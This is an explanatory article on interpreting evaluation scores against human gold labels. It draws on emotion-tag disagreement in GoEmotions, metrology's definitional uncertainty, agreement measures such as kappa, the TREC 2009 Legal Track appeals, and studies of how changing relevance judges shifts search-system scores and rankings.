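# How to read evaluation scores measured against human gold labels

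## What a gold label records and what it leaves open

Researchers often test a classifier, a search engine or a language model by comparing its answers with people's answers. People first judge each item in a set, such as emails, medical images or online comments. A *gold label* is the recorded verdict that the evaluation treats as the right answer for an item. Researchers then run the system on the same items, and its score summarises how often its answers match the gold labels. The score directly measures agreement with those people's verdicts. Readers usually want to know how often the system was right, and inferring that from agreement requires an argument about where the labels came from.

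### One comment and its label

In 2020, a team from Google, Stanford and Amazon built the GoEmotions dataset by asking people to tag 58,000 Reddit comments with 28 emotion categories. One of the comments was "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* lists the tags that five people gave this comment. One chose excitement and joy, one approval and relief, one admiration, one gratitude, and one approval and desire. The team kept a tag only if at least two readers had chosen it, so the gold label is "approval", which three of the five readers had not chosen.

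Suppose a system reads the comment and answers "relief". The evaluation counts a miss, and there are three possible explanations:

1. The system is wrong. The comment conveys approval, and the system misread it.
2. The label is wrong under the standard. If, say, the instructions asked for the writer's feeling about the end of the wait, a careful reader would have chosen relief.
3. The standard does not settle the item. Both tags are reasonable answers to the question that the team asked.

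The score is the same in all three cases. Based on the tags alone, the last explanation seems most likely here, since five people gave five different answers. But faulty grading is also a real possibility. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the computational results of published papers. Kucharski recounts how Claude Opus 4.5's score on it rose after the model's answers exposed errors in the grading procedure that people had built. He quotes Sayash Kapoor, who remarked that such tasks often stay unsolved because of grading bugs.

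Five terms help to keep these explanations apart. The *judgement standard* is the definition of "correct" that a verdict should apply, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *label error* is a gold label that is clearly wrong under that standard. An *arguable item* is one on which informed people applying the same standard can reasonably disagree. A *ruling* is a verdict on one item by a person whose decision everyone else treats as final. *Ground truth* is what is actually true, regardless of any judge's verdict. Many writers on machine learning also use "ground truth" loosely for gold labels, which makes it easy to confuse the label with the truth. For the Reddit comment, the ground truth in the strict sense might be what the writer felt while typing, which none of the five readers could observe.

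The usual way to tell a label error from an arguable item is a *neutral re-read*, a fresh verdict by someone who does not know the earlier label, the system's answer, or which side a change would favour. Knowing the earlier label or the system's answer may sway the reader towards it, and knowing who would gain from a change gives the reader a motive to favour one side. One neutral re-read that contradicts the label is only a second opinion, but it becomes good evidence of a label error when the re-reader can point to the part of the standard that the label breaks. If several neutral re-readers disagree, and people on each side can defend their verdict from the standard, the item is probably arguable.

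### Four ways to fix an answer

Whether a label can be wrong depends on what makes an answer right. At least four things can make an answer right, and each has everyday examples.

- A fact that anyone can measure. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a livestock competition in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds. Anyone who doubted that figure could put the animal back on the scale.
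- A fact that judges observe imperfectly. Three bystanders see a car cross a junction where there is no camera. The light was red or it was not, but the bystanders stood in different places and their accounts differ.
- A written rule. A shop refunds goods that customers return "unused within 30 days". The rule plainly excludes a jacket that comes back on day 45. It is much less clear about a jacket that the customer wore around the house for an hour to see whether it fitted.
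- A ruling that is final. First prize at a village cake show goes to whichever cake the judge picks. Other people may think another cake tasted better, but they cannot show that another cake won.

The cake judge's final pick creates the fact that it reports, but not every final decision does. A shop's manager can have the last word on refunds and still break the shop's written rule. Evaluations that rely on an expert's final word can be of either type, and it is worth asking which before calling the expert's verdicts "truth".

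One item can also move between these cases when the standard changes. Under one standard, the right answer for a comment is what the writer felt, which readers observe imperfectly. Under another, it is the set of tags that at least two of the five readers chose, which anyone can count and which may differ from what the writer felt.

### Agreement, correctness and purpose

A score against gold labels measures only how well the answers match the labels. People who quote a score may instead take it to show whether the answers are correct under the judgement standard, or whether that standard suits the purpose the answers are for.

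GoEmotions shows that a good match with gold labels can be far from correct. The team trained BERT, a language model, on the consensus labels, and it reached an F1 score of 0.46 (F1 summarises hits and misses on a scale from 0 to 1). Kucharski then scored the human annotators against the same consensus and found that the model did better than 87% of them. He concludes at most that the model had learned the rule the researchers used to combine the tags, which is a much weaker claim than that it reads emotion better than most people.

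That seems right, and the comparison was also uneven. The model had trained on consensus labels, whereas the annotators were giving their own view of each comment and nobody had asked them to predict what the others would choose. The model also did poorly at first on other datasets with emotion labels, and improved only after further training on labels from each one. This fits Kucharski's reading, but it is weaker evidence because datasets can differ in their texts and categories as well as in their annotators' habits.

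A mismatch is no safer a guide. In the CORE-Bench case, some answers that the grader had marked as failures were right.

A correct label isn't necessarily useful either. Even if "approval" is the correct tag for the September comment, it doesn't help a company that wants to find customers annoyed by a delay. One reader who replied to Kucharski's essay would have called the mood "impatient but placated", which includes the annoyance that "approval" leaves out. The company needs a different labeling standard, since better annotators would not solve this problem.

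An evaluator can close the gap between agreement and correctness by defining what counts as correct. Kucharski describes three ways to choose that standard when judgement is subjective. The evaluator can name one expert and measure how well a system reproduces that person's verdicts. She can make the consensus itself the target, which Kucharski compares to LIBOR, the London interest-rate benchmark. LIBOR was an average of estimates submitted by banks rather than a true market rate, but traders still worked hard to predict it. Or she can ask the system to predict how people's answers spread across the options, which keeps the disagreement as information. (The older Dawid–Skene model is related and estimates how reliable each annotator is, but it still assumes a single underlying label.) If the consensus is the target, matching it is correct by definition, and the remaining question is whether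 anybody has a use for predictions of it. Traders clearly did for LIBOR, but the case still has to be made for emotion tags.

### Definitional uncertainty

Metrologists, who study measurement, faced the problem of an unsettled standard long ago. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines the *measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". The word "intended" matters because an instrument may measure a different quantity. If the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but the rod on the bench is at 23 °C, the instrument measures its length at 23 °C, and somebody has to correct the result.

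JCGM defines definitional uncertainty as the part of measurement uncertainty "resulting from the finite amount of detail in the definition of a ...". According to a note to the definition, this is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand.

A steel bar about one metre long shows why. The measurand is "the length of the bar at room temperature". Ordinary steel expands by roughly 12 micrometres per metre for each degree Celsius, so if one technician measures the bar at 18 °C and another at 23 °C, their results differ by about 60 micrometres. Both technicians are right, because both temperatures are room temperature. They wouldn't notice the difference with a ruler good to half a millimetre, but they would with an instrument good to one micrometre. With an instrument ten times better than that, the results would still be about 60 micrometres apart, and each technician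 would simply know one of the two lengths more exactly.

A more detailed definition removes the gap. Once the measurand is defined as "the length of the bar at 20 °C", the technician at 23 °C subtracts about 36 micrometres, the technician at 18 °C adds about 24, and their results agree. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard guide to measurement uncertainty, uses a bar of the same length to show that the detail needed depends on the accuracy required. The definition should state a temperature and an air pressure, and perhaps how the bar is supported, if the length is needed to the micrometre, but it needs none of these for millimetre accuracy.

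In its entry on the true value of a quantity, JCGM says that because no definition is complete, there is strictly a set of true values consistent with it. When definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the other uncertainties, the quantity can be said to have an "essentially unique" true value. Most people treat gold labels this way, usually without checking whether the definitional uncertainty is negligible.

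In labelling, the judgement standard corresponds closely to the definition of the measurand, and the annotators to the instrument. Careful annotators make fewer label errors, and more annotators give a steadier average, but neither makes the standard more specific. If the standard does not determine whether an item counts as approval or relief, a hundred annotators will yield a reliable percentage for each label without settling which is correct.

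This remains a parallel, though, because the current third edition of the vocabulary reserves "measurement" for quantities, and an emotion tag is a *nominal property*, a category without any order. Metrologists are now extending the vocabulary to such cases. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a decision to put a fourth edition to a vote. They also mention a November 2025 workshop where one of JCGM's working groups noted that uncertainty is relevant to classification by AI. The draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), adds a chapter on nominal properties that replaces "measurement" with "examination" and "measurand" with "examinand". It has an entry for "examination uncertainty" but no separate entry for a definitional part, and it may still change. The official definition therefore does not yet cover gold labels, but the reasoning behind it still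 applies, because it requires only a definition that more than one answer can satisfy.

### The basic measures

Most scores in this field come from a small table of counts. For example, a shop might want to find the complaints among 200 customer messages. People label every message, and a system classifies the same messages.

| | Gold label: complaint | Gold label: not a complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
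| System: complaint | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| System: not a complaint | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

- *Accuracy* is the share of all items on which system and label match: (30 + 140) / 200 = 85%.
- *Precision* is the share of the system's positive answers that the labels confirm: 30 / 50 = 60%.
- *Recall* is the share of the labelled positives that the system finds: 30 / 40 = 75%. In medicine the same figure goes by the name *sensitivity*.
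- *Specificity* is the share of the labelled negatives that the system leaves alone: 140 / 160 = 87.5%.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. Metrologists define two of these terms differently, with accuracy as closeness to the true value and precision as the closeness of repeated measurements to one another. In the table, "accuracy" means only closeness to the labels.

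The table also shows how arguable items affect a score. Suppose that ten of the 200 messages are arguable, and that the system matches the gold label on six of them and misses on four. A different but equally defensible set of labels could turn those six matches into misses, which gives 164 matches and an accuracy of 82%. Another could turn the four misses into matches, which gives 174 matches and an accuracy of 87%. The same answers could therefore score anywhere from 82% to 87% under labels that the standard permits.

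Accuracy has a further weakness. A system that never answers "complaint" matches 160 of the 200 labels and scores 80%, only five points below the real system. *Chance-corrected agreement*, usually in the form of Cohen's *kappa*, allows for this. Write *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement that would arise if system and labels kept their overall rates of "complaint" but had no connection with each other. Then

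κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The system answers "complaint" on 25% of messages, and 20% of the gold labels are "complaint". By chance, both would be positive on 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of messages and both negative on 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, so chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. For the system that never answers "complaint", observed and chance agreement are both 0.80, so kappa is zero. Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on skill, which makes kappas from different datasets hard to compare. If half of the system's answers and half of the labels were "complaint", the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

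### What agreement between judges can show

The same formula works for two people, where it measures how consistently they label. Researchers commonly report kappa between annotators as evidence that their labels are sound, but consistent annotators can share the same error. Suppose two clerks in the shop with the 30-day refund rule both learned the job when the limit was 14 days. They agree on every return, so their kappa is 1, but they are wrong about every unused item that comes back between day 15 and day 30. A third clerk with the same training would repeat the error, while a neutral reader who checked the returns against the current rule would find it quickly.

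Low agreement is just as easy to over-read, because people can often disagree about a question that has a right answer. Suppose two bystanders at the junction without a camera watch many cars, half of which cross on red. Each bystander is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), which makes 58%. Chance alone gives 50%, so kappa is 0.16. Many researchers would take that to mean the task is hopelessly subjective, even though each car either crossed on red or did not. Galton's hundreds of competitors also disagreed with one another, but their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the ox weighed.

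Averaging worked there because the ox had an actual weight, and the guesses were scattered around it. Two careful clerks who disagree about whether a jacket worn for an hour is "unused" could produce the same kappa of 0.16, but their average would not estimate anything until the shop decided what "unused" means.

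## Disputed rulings in legal document review

In a lawsuit, a senior lawyer has to decide what a document request covers, much as a shop's manager can decide what "unused" means in the refund rule. Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can request documents from the other, and the recipient must search its files for every document the request covers. Lawyers call these documents *responsive*. A large company may hold hundreds of thousands of emails, so vendors sell software that looks for the responsive ones, and lawyers want to know how many it finds.

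The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search experiments run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, set up a Legal Track to measure this. The 2009 round is especially useful for studying gold labels because the organisers published counts from before and after senior lawyers ruled on disputes. Two participants later re-read a sample of the documents whose labels the lawyers had overturned, to find out whether the original labels were wrong or merely debatable.

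### From a request to a gold label

The organisers of the TREC 2009 Legal Track wrote a mock complaint for a securities fraud case and used 569,034 real emails from the energy company Enron (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009, *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*). The case came with seven requests for documents, which TREC calls topics. Topic 204 was a request for anything about shredding, deleting, altering or keeping documents, and Topic 207 was for anything about fantasy football, gambling on football and related activities.

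Each topic had its own *Topic Authority*, a lawyer who played the senior attorney certifying to the court that a client's response is complete. The Topic Authority made the final decision on which documents were responsive, and could consider legal strategy as well as a document's subject. Each of the eleven competing teams, eight of them from companies, could normally question the Topic Authority for up to ten hours per topic before submitting its list of responsive messages.

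The organisers then drew a sample of messages for each topic. The Topic Authority wrote guidelines, based largely on the answers the teams had already received, and first-pass reviewers used them to mark each document in the sample as responsive or not. Volunteers, mostly law students, reviewed four topics, and two professional review firms reviewed the other three. One reviewer, who seems to have misunderstood the assignment, marked 64% of a batch as responsive, against an average of 9% in the other batches for the topic. Many of the documents this reviewer marked as responsive fitted other topics, such as football, and the organisers discarded the batch.

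Next, the teams received the first-pass labels for their topics, along with preliminary scores. They could appeal any label they thought conflicted with the Topic Authority's view, but they had to give their grounds. The Topic Authority ruled on every appeal, and there was no second round.

Each ruling became the gold label for its document. If nobody appealed, the first-pass label became the gold label. That happened with about 94% of the labels, so the typical gold label in this collection is a single judgment by a law student or contract reviewer that no Topic Authority checked.

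### What the appeals changed

*Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) reports that the teams appealed 2,976 labels and that the Topic Authorities overturned 2,652 of them (89%). The table combines these counts with the number of appeals from an earlier version of the study, *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011).

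| First-pass label | Documents | Appealed | Overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 5,386 | 1,658 | 1,552 | 28.8% |
| Not responsive | 41,913 | 1,312 | 1,100 | 2.6% |
| Total | 47,299 | 2,970 | 2,652 | 5.6% |

The article's text gives a larger total of 49,285 documents. The difference consists of 1,980 documents that the reviewers left unjudged, for instance because they were illegible, too long or not in English, and six that remain unexplained. The table also lists six fewer appeals than the 2,976 in the text, so the same six documents may be missing from both counts.

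The first pass missed 1,100 (22%) of the 4,934 documents that ended up with a responsive label, even though reviewers look far more reliable when they answered "not responsive". Responsive documents were rare, so the "not responsive" group was large, and a small share of it was still a lot of documents. The 2.6% also depends on counting every unappealed label as correct. On Topic 206, the teams appealed none of the 6,860 "not responsive" labels, so the article's table shows 100% agreement between the reviewers and a Topic Authority who had not ruled on any of them. Hedin and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion from the scores on that topic.

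The appeals changed some scores greatly. Hedin and colleagues report only the final scores, but readers can calculate F1 under the first-pass labels from the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Topic | Team | F1, first-pass labels | F1, final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 (prepay transactions) | Waterloo | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| 201 | Clearwell | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 202 (transactions under an accounting rule) | Waterloo | 0.25 | 0.76 |
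| 202 | Clearwell | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 204 (document destruction) | H5 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 205 (energy schedules and bids) | Equivio | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 205 | Clearwell | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 207 (football) | Waterloo | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Revising the first-pass labels changed both the scores and the ranking. Clearwell had led on Topics 201, 202 and 205 under the first-pass labels, but lost the lead on all three after the revision.

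Topic 201 shows how much a few labels can change a score. No team had submitted 562,971 of the messages, and the organisers sampled 1,927 of those, so each sampled message represented about 292. First-pass reviewers marked 72 of them responsive, which implied that every team had missed the same 21,000 or so responsive messages. After the appeals, only one message in this sample still counted as responsive. The estimated number of responsive messages in the whole collection fell from about 22,800 to 1,524, and the University of Waterloo team's recall rose from 4% to 78% without any change in its answers.

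Appeals are a form of *one-sided re-reading*, since teams have a reason to challenge only the labels they disagree with. Hedin and colleagues found that teams that appealed a larger share of their disagreements also achieved more of the improvement open to them, with a correlation of 0.86. They caution that a team that understood the Topic Authority well would do better in both its original search and its appeals.

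Whether Waterloo deserved 0.07 or 0.84 therefore depends on what kind of disagreement the appeals resolved. If most of the overturned labels were errors, the final score is the better one. If most of the documents were arguable, the Topic Authority was choosing between two defensible answers, and neither score is more correct than the other.

### Seven review teams and twenty-five T's

Many people in the field already suspected that most disagreements were over arguable cases. Barnett and Godjevac, in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, describe a company choosing a document review vendor. After about three hours of training on the subject matter, five vendors and two law firms reviewed the same 28,000 documents, judging each email and its attachments as one unit. All seven groups agreed on only 43% of these units, and the share each marked responsive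 ranged from 23% to 54%. The company had hoped to grade the vendors against the law firms' labels, but it decided that neither firm's labels were accurate enough, and it could not name a winner.

Barnett and Godjevac argue that responsiveness is a matter of degree, and that reviewers who must answer yes or no each draw the line in a different place. Their figures suggest that this explains only part of the disagreement. If all seven groups had ranked the emails in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line, they would have agreed on about 69% of them (the 23% that the strictest group called responsive plus the 46% that the most generous group called non-responsive). They agreed on far fewer. Differences in where reviewers within each group drew the line could have lowered agreement further, but so could carelessness or different ideas about the subject.

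Other studies found similar disagreement. When Herbert Roitblat and colleagues had two teams re-review documents from a real case, one team matched the original review on 76% of them and the other on 72%. *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* (Webber, 2012) gives kappas of only 0.16 and 0.15 for the same comparisons.

Grossman and Cormack cite Barnett and Godjevac, along with Eli Nelson and the lawyer Ralph Losey, for the view that responsiveness is a matter of opinion and no gold standard can exist. Barnett and Godjevac's own claim is weaker. They call the true gold standard "an illusion" because subject experts rarely review the documents themselves, but they accept an expert's review of a small number of documents as a gold standard. Losey's blog, e-Discovery Team, has a better example of the stronger view. Its *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track*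 (2012) reports that Webber, Chandar and Carterette considered relevance judgements inherently fuzzy and human error only part of the explanation.

Grossman and Cormack answered first with a game. They drew 25 letter T's and asked eleven people, most of them well-known lawyers and judges in the field, to pick out the ones that were taller than they were wide, without a ruler. Losey and Grossman were both among the players. The players gave nine different sets of answers, and two of them agreed on only 12% of the T's.

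The height of every T differed from its width by more than 5%, so anyone with a ruler could have found which was greater. Nine of the T's were taller than they were wide. The best player classified 96% of the T's correctly and the worst 48%.

Like the bystanders at the junction, the players disagreed about a question that had a right answer. But the game is no evidence that responsiveness is like height, and Grossman and Cormack do not claim that it is. Height can be measured with a ruler, which works the same way for everyone. The closest equivalent for documents is the request and the written guidelines, which a person has to interpret.

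### Re-reading the overturned labels

To find the cause of the disagreements in the track itself, Grossman and Cormack re-read documents to which the first-pass reviewer and the Topic Authority had given opposite labels. They separated errors from arguable documents by asking whether an informed person could reasonably argue for either label, given the request and the guidelines.

The football topic has examples of each. A clear case is a January 2002 email with the subject "FFL Dues", which reads "You owe $80 for fantasy football. When can you pay?" A contract attorney marked it not responsive, but the request names fantasy football, and it is hard to think of an argument for excluding the email.

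The arguable case is an email about the television show *Temptation Island 2*. The writer mentions the show's "cute guy lawyers" and adds, "I bet you probably watch that manly Monday night Football." Under the guidelines, jokes about football are not responsive unless they refer to a specific player, team or game. A reviewer could exclude the email as a joke that names no particular game, or include it because the remark is teasing rather than a joke about football, or because a Monday night broadcast is specific enough. The guidelines do not define a football joke or specify how precise a reference to a game must be. The Topic Authority ruled the email responsive, which determined its gold label, but the ruling is still open to dispute.

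For each topic and direction of change, Grossman and Cormack drew 50 overturned labels at random, or took all of them if there were fewer than 50. One of the two then read each document. They judged that the Topic Authority was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, with about 5% arguable. Both had expected most of the documents to be arguable.

The results varied between topics. On Topic 201, 20% of the sampled rulings that changed a label to "responsive" were arguable. The largest group by far was the 882 labels changed to "not responsive" on Topic 205, and 14% of the rulings sampled from it were clearly wrong. The samples were about equal in size but the groups were not, so weighting each group by its size changes the overall shares slightly. With that weighting, the Topic Authorities were clearly right in about 88% of cases and clearly wrong in about 8%, while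 4% were arguable.

On this evidence, most of the overturned first-pass labels were errors, and Waterloo's 0.84 is much closer to a fair score than its 0.07. But Grossman and Cormack, who produced the evidence, were close to the events. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for Topic 204, and Cormack had competed for Waterloo, whose appeals led to 1,336 of the 2,652 overturned labels. They did not describe hiding the earlier labels from the re-reader, so most of their readings do not qualify as neutral re-reads. In their favour, they acknowledged that they were not independent, published the documents so that others could check them, and had predicted the opposite result.

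### When the Topic Authority disagrees with herself

Grossman's two roles made a further test possible. Cormack had re-read the sample for Topic 204 and questioned ten of her rulings. He thought one was clearly wrong and the other nine arguable. Grossman then judged the ten documents again, in random order, without seeing any earlier labels. In 2009 she could answer only "responsive" or "not responsive", but this time she could also answer "arguable".

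Grossman repeated her ruling on five documents, reversed it on three and called two arguable. All three reversals restored the first-pass reviewer's label. One of the three reversed documents discusses deleting redundant copies of some credit approval lists. Grossman had ruled it not responsive in 2009, but this time she found it responsive. Elsewhere in the article, Grossman and Cormack use it as an example of an arguable document, because it isn't clear whether deleting spare copies counts as destroying documents.

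The ten documents were the hardest in a sample of 100 overturned labels, and Cormack had agreed with her on the other 90, so five out of ten doesn't estimate how consistent she was in general. But the test still shows a problem with treating her rulings as the truth.

If responsive means whatever the Topic Authority decides, her rulings cannot be wrong, just as the cake judge's choice cannot be. Webber describes the track this way, and says that a reviewer who disagrees with the Topic Authority has made an error, not merely expressed another opinion. Under that standard, the credit-list email was not responsive in 2009 and became responsive when she read it again, so it makes no sense to ask which ruling was correct. Grossman and Cormack could count some rulings as "clearly incorrect" only because they treated the request and the guidelines as the authority. Under their standard, the Topic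 Authority can be wrong, as the shop manager can.

That seems the better way to read the labels, at least for anyone who wants to know whether software finds the documents a request covers. It also makes the quality of the guidelines more important. Webber tested how much guidelines help by having two high-school students judge messages for Topic 204, some using only the request and others using the Topic Authority's five pages of guidelines. Agreement between the students hardly changed, with kappa at 0.52 without the guidelines and 0.53 with them. Against the official labels, one student's kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.56 and the other's fell from 0.71 to 0.64, but neither change was statistically significant.

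After the students re-read some of the messages together, their kappa with each other rose to at least 0.95, but neither student's kappa with the Topic Authority's official labels went above 0.69. This suggests that readers given a written standard may still judge documents noticeably differently from the person who wrote it. The experiment had only two readers and one topic, so it cannot show that guidelines are useless, and Webber does not claim this.

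### How many documents were arguable?

Grossman and Cormack estimate that only about 0.45% of all the documents were arguable. They multiply the 5% of labels that teams appealed by the 90% of appeals that succeeded and by the 10% of successful appeals that they call borderline.

Two of these figures need correcting. The appeals covered 6% of the documents (2,976 of 49,285). The 10% combines arguable documents with those on which the Topic Authority was clearly wrong, which are a different problem. With each group again weighted by its size, the re-reading implies that about 116 of the documents with overturned labels were arguable. That is about 0.25% of the 47,299 labeled documents, even lower than the published estimate.

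But the calculation assumes that no other documents were arguable, and nobody re-read the rest to check. The rest included 324 documents on which a team had appealed and lost. These are an obvious place to look for arguable cases, because a team had given reasons for one label and the Topic Authority had preferred the other. If half of them were arguable, the total would more than double.

The far larger gap is the roughly 44,000 labels that nobody appealed. Grossman and Cormack reason that the teams probably agreed with most of these labels, since they had the chance and the incentive to appeal. Webber gives this some support, noting evidence that the appeals on certain topics were reasonably thorough at finding clear errors. But on Topic 203, the University at Buffalo's system disagreed with 944 first-pass labels, and the team appealed only 22. The company Logik disagreed with more than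 5,000 labels across two topics and appealed none. Many of those disagreements were probably the systems' mistakes, but the lack of appeals does not show that anyone had checked.

Even thorough appeals would find errors more reliably than they would find arguable documents. A team that wants to improve its score will concentrate on appeals it expects to win, and it has a much stronger case for the $80 fantasy football debt than for the remark about Monday night football. Some arguable documents also never cause a disagreement. If two readers independently choose either label with equal probability, they will agree on half of the arguable documents. Grossman and Cormack point out that these cases do not matter for their main question of why the observed disagreements arose. The cases still matter for the 0.45%, because a document can be arguable even when its readers agree.

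If even 1% of the unappealed documents were arguable, that would add about 443 documents to the 116 and bring the overall share of arguable documents to about 1.2%. The re-reading therefore supports the claim that most overturned labels were errors, but it gives only a rough minimum for the number of arguable documents in the sample. It is even weaker evidence about the whole email collection, because the organisers deliberately over-sampled messages that at least one team had submitted. Grossman and Cormack warn against using their results to estimate error rates for the whole collection.

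A better estimate would need a random sample of all the labels, including those nobody appealed. At least two neutral re-readers would judge each document responsive, not responsive or arguable, and point to the part of the request or guidelines that supports their answer. Two readers are necessary because people can also disagree about what is arguable. In the blind test on Topic 204, Cormack called nine of the ten documents arguable and Grossman called two arguable, but only one document was called arguable by both. Grossman and Cormack stress that they never gave opposite clear answers, but they could have done so on only one document, the one Cormack didn't call arguable.

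The sample would also have to be fairly large. Even if the readers found no arguable documents in a random sample of 600, the true share could be as high as about 0.5% at the 95% confidence level.

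## Archive emails and search results judged again

When the Topic Authorities revised the Legal Track's labels, the teams' scores and their order both changed. Researchers who test search engines had some reason to expect the order to stay much the same. In the 1990s, Ellen Voorhees of NIST found that when somebody else judges the documents, systems' scores (their *levels*) shift, but their order by score (their *ranking*) hardly changes.

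The finding mattered because disagreement between judges had already ruined at least one experiment. In *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, Saracevic (2008) recounts that the first search test on record, in the early 1950s, failed when two competing groups disagreed about which documents were relevant.

### New judges for old searches

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000) is the journal version of Voorhees (1998), which used material from TREC-4, the fourth round of the conference. In TREC-4, 33 systems each returned a ranked list of documents for every search topic. For each topic, TREC pooled the top 100 documents from each list, and the person who wrote the topic judged every document in the pool to produce the official labels.

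Two more assessors then judged each topic without knowing the verdicts of the topic's author. If the author had judged more than 200 documents relevant, the new assessors judged a random 200 of them, and the same limit applied to documents the author had judged not relevant. Voorhees dropped one topic because one of the new assessors found nothing relevant, which left 48.

The assessors often disagreed. The usual measure of agreement is *overlap*, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. Voorhees found overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 between the author and the two new assessors. These figures are probably too high for the whole pool. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that the new assessors saw about 91% of the documents the author had accepted but only 14% of those she had rejected, so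 they had few chances to accept a document she had rejected. Extrapolating to the whole pool lowers the overlaps to about 0.30 and 0.35.

Disagreement on that scale has a large effect on score levels. A system that returned exactly the documents the topic's author wanted would score 100% for precision and recall on her labels. On the pool-wide estimates, it would score roughly 51% precision and 47% recall against one new assessor's labels, and 62% and 40% against the other's.

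The ranking was much steadier. With three judges for each of 48 topics, an evaluator can build a set of labels by picking one judge per topic, which allows 3⁴⁸ sets. Voorhees scored the systems on a sample of these sets and compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is based on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 if no pair changes order, 0 if half of them do, and −1 if all of them do. NIST's *Consistency* gives the mean tau as 0.938. With 33 systems there are 528 pairs, so on average only about 16 changed order.

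NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* has a similar result for adjudicated labels. Rankings based on a single judge's labels had a mean tau of 0.956 with the ranking based on adjudicated labels. Someone who only wants to know which system is better may therefore gain little from paying for adjudication.

In her slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees treats a test collection as a tool for comparing systems and calls the absolute score "not meaningful". A company that reads "recall 80%" as a promise to find four out of five relevant documents is going beyond what her experiments support.

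### Why the order can survive

Suppose a new judge is stricter and rejects 30% of the documents that the old judge accepted from each system. A system with 60% precision drops to 42%, and one with 50% drops to 35%. Both scores are much lower, but the systems rank in the same order.

Real judges are less even-handed than that on any single topic, but NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* gives two reasons why this usually does little harm. Most topics have a core of documents that every assessor accepts, and systems tend to rank these above the marginal ones. Scores are also averaged over many topics, which tends to cancel out a judge's preferences, since a judge who happens to favour one system on one topic is likely to favour another system elsewhere.

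Whether a ranking survives a change of judge also depends on the size of the lead and the number of topics averaged. If a new judge moves the gap between two systems by about 10 points on a typical topic, in a random direction, the average gap over *n* independent topics moves by about 10/√*n* points. That is 1.4 points for 50 topics, 4.5 for five and 10 for one. A real lead of five points is fairly safe with 50 topics but could easily disappear with five. A lead of half a point isn't safe in either case.

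The Legal Track scored each topic separately, so Clearwell's lead didn't have the protection of averaging. It also compared teams whose staff had put a lot of judgement into their searches. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* notes that disagreement may change the ranking more in such cases, because a team does well when the assessor happens to interpret the request the same way.

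More topics do not help if the judges differ in the same direction every time. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) reports this result from a test of health searches. The queries came from people who had seen images or videos of a symptom, such as "dry red and scaly feet in children" for ringworm, and five paid medical students made the official labels. Palotti and colleagues also tried new labels from unpaid medical students, who judged the pages as a class exercise, new labels from laypeople, and random labels. The table shows Kendall's tau between the ranking of 42 search runs under the official labels and their ranking under each alternative. Average precision gives a system more credit for placing relevant pages early.

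| Alternative labels | Tau, precision in top ten | Tau, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Another paid student's, or a combination of two | 0.90–0.94 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Unpaid medical students' | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Laypeople's | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The paid students look almost interchangeable, but this test was easy to pass because only 13 of the 66 queries had a second paid judge and the other labels stayed the same. The unpaid students' labels are more worrying, because on mean average precision they reproduced the official ranking hardly better than random labels did.

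Palotti and colleagues' explanation is that the paid students judged whether a page supported the right diagnosis for the case, while the unpaid students tended to judge whether it matched the words of the query. The unpaid students could therefore accept a page about dry feet even if it would never lead anyone to a diagnosis of ringworm. Their labels will consistently favour a system that is good at matching words.

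Random labels reached a tau of 0.60 here, so a value that looks like moderate support for a set of labels can arise without any judgement. A likely explanation is that pages nobody judged count as not relevant, so a system can gain simply by returning the same pages as the other systems.

### A modern collection, re-judged in 2025

Voorhees's judges had topic descriptions that explained what the searcher wanted, but many newer collections have only the query. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), Parry, Fröbe and colleagues repeated her experiment on one of the most heavily used of these newer collections, from the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track. It has 43 queries, passages of about 30 words, and four grades from "non-relevant" to "perfectly relevant". Eight academics who work on search judged the passages, two to each query. They knew that someone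 had already graded the passages but didn't know the grades.

Agreement was low. In the comparisons that included the original judge, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 on the four grades, and from 0.28 to 0.31 when the grades were merged into relevant and not relevant. The new judges agreed with each other somewhat better, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.47 on the merged grades.

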